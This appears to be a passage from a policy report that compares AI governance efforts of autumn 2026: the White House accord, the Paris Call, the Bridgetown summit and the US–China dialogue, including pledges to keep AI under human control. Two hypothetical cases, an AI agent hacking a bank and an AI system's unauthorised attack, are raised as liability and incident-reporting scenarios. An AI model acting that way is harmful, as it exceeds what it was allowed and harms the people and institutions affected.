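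Early AI rules have been easier to undo than this objection suggests. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Laws are much harder to cancel than executive orders, but Colorado postponed its AI law in 2025 before it took effect, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems and softened other rules.

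Three or four reversals are too few to estimate the chance of lock-in, and they may reflect an unusual period in which governments feared falling behind in AI. Still, they suggest that people who want lasting rules have at least as much reason to worry as people who fear permanent ones. A small reporting duty is probably among the easier rules to repeal, since companies do not have to rebuild their products around it. Lock-in would be a greater danger with a licensing system, because companies that already had licences would have a strong interest in preserving it.

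### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

Four initiatives in the autumn of 2026 addressed many of the same issues as these laws. None is legally enforceable, and none is known to have committed money to new research on AI's dangers.

| Initiative | Does it bind? | Does it fund risk research? | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | No | No funding reported | Other governments, Microsoft and Chinese developers |
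| US–China dialogue, agreed in September | No treaty or published duties | No funding announced | Every other country |
| Paris Call, November | No | No | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| Bridgetown summit, November | No | No, though it proposed a fund for capacity-building | No known commitment from the United States or China |

#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press describes it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Brussels Times says the accord focuses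 mainly on self-regulation.

Like the Illinois law, the accord calls for audits, but no regulator can punish a company that dismisses its auditor or ignores the findings. The accord might still make it easier to pass a law requiring audits later, because the companies have accepted them in principle. It could also make such a law harder to pass, if politicians decide that a voluntary promise is enough.

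#### The Paris Call

On 9 November governments and companies signed the Paris Call at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate", and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository for them.

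The repository is the part of the declaration that would help researchers most, because a common format would make test results easier to compare. But the declaration does not provide a budget for it or specify who will run it. Signatories would also decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, so they might withhold the most worrying results.

Governments and companies commit to sharing information about incidents and to early warning systems, and they support strengthening existing incident reporting arrangements. They leave open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration sets no common limit on risk and no penalty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks means of enforcement. The signatories' commitment to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise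 could have more force than the rest, but only in countries that have such standards.

Accounts differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. According to UN News, Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Some may have joined later, since ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) says the Call remained open to new signatories. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

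Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both the Dutch government's list and the list of signatories to the White House accord. Google and Meta accepted an accord with their own government but not the Paris Call. Macron has suggested that governments could put pressure on companies that stay out by making agreement to the Call's principles a condition of access to their markets. That would turn a voluntary commitment into something close to a binding rule without a global treaty. It would work much better for a large market than for a small one.

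#### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risk, according to The Times of Israel. At the end, he announced a milder call for them to "begin discussions". It listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do all this alone. Much of this would produce evidence if governments made it compulsory.

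Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the summit sought common principles and methods for countries to adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the outcome as a political appeal with no firm financial promises, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

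Guterres's proposed capacity-building fund has a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, according to Berliner Zeitung. That is almost 90 times the first round of the Alignment Project. The summit's declaration named no donors. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

This money would meet a real need. According to Mediafax, a UN official told the summit that rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A duty to report incidents is of little use in a country where nobody can investigate them. Local tests would also fill a gap in the research. In a brief on capacity-building published on the eve of the summit, the UN Panel noted that models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles.

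The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted more than shared principles. When asked, she agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She thinks the power to switch a model off should be a condition of sale. A small country could write that condition into its own contracts without waiting for a treaty, although a large supplier might refuse unless several countries asked together.

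Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to maintain the one-year deadline. Mediafax reports that Guterres will urge his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI.

#### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China were more willing to deal with each other. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

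On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents. If this works, it could give each government evidence that no UN body can compel the other to provide. It might also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking an AI system's unauthorised attack for a deliberate one.

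Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. Besides the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the planned session on testing methods or whether the alert channel is working.

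The rivalry continued that week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent calling some Chinese models "dangerous" and arguing that an American lead is the best defence against them. A government with that view has reason to share a warning about an accident, but much less reason to share the results of its best tests. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
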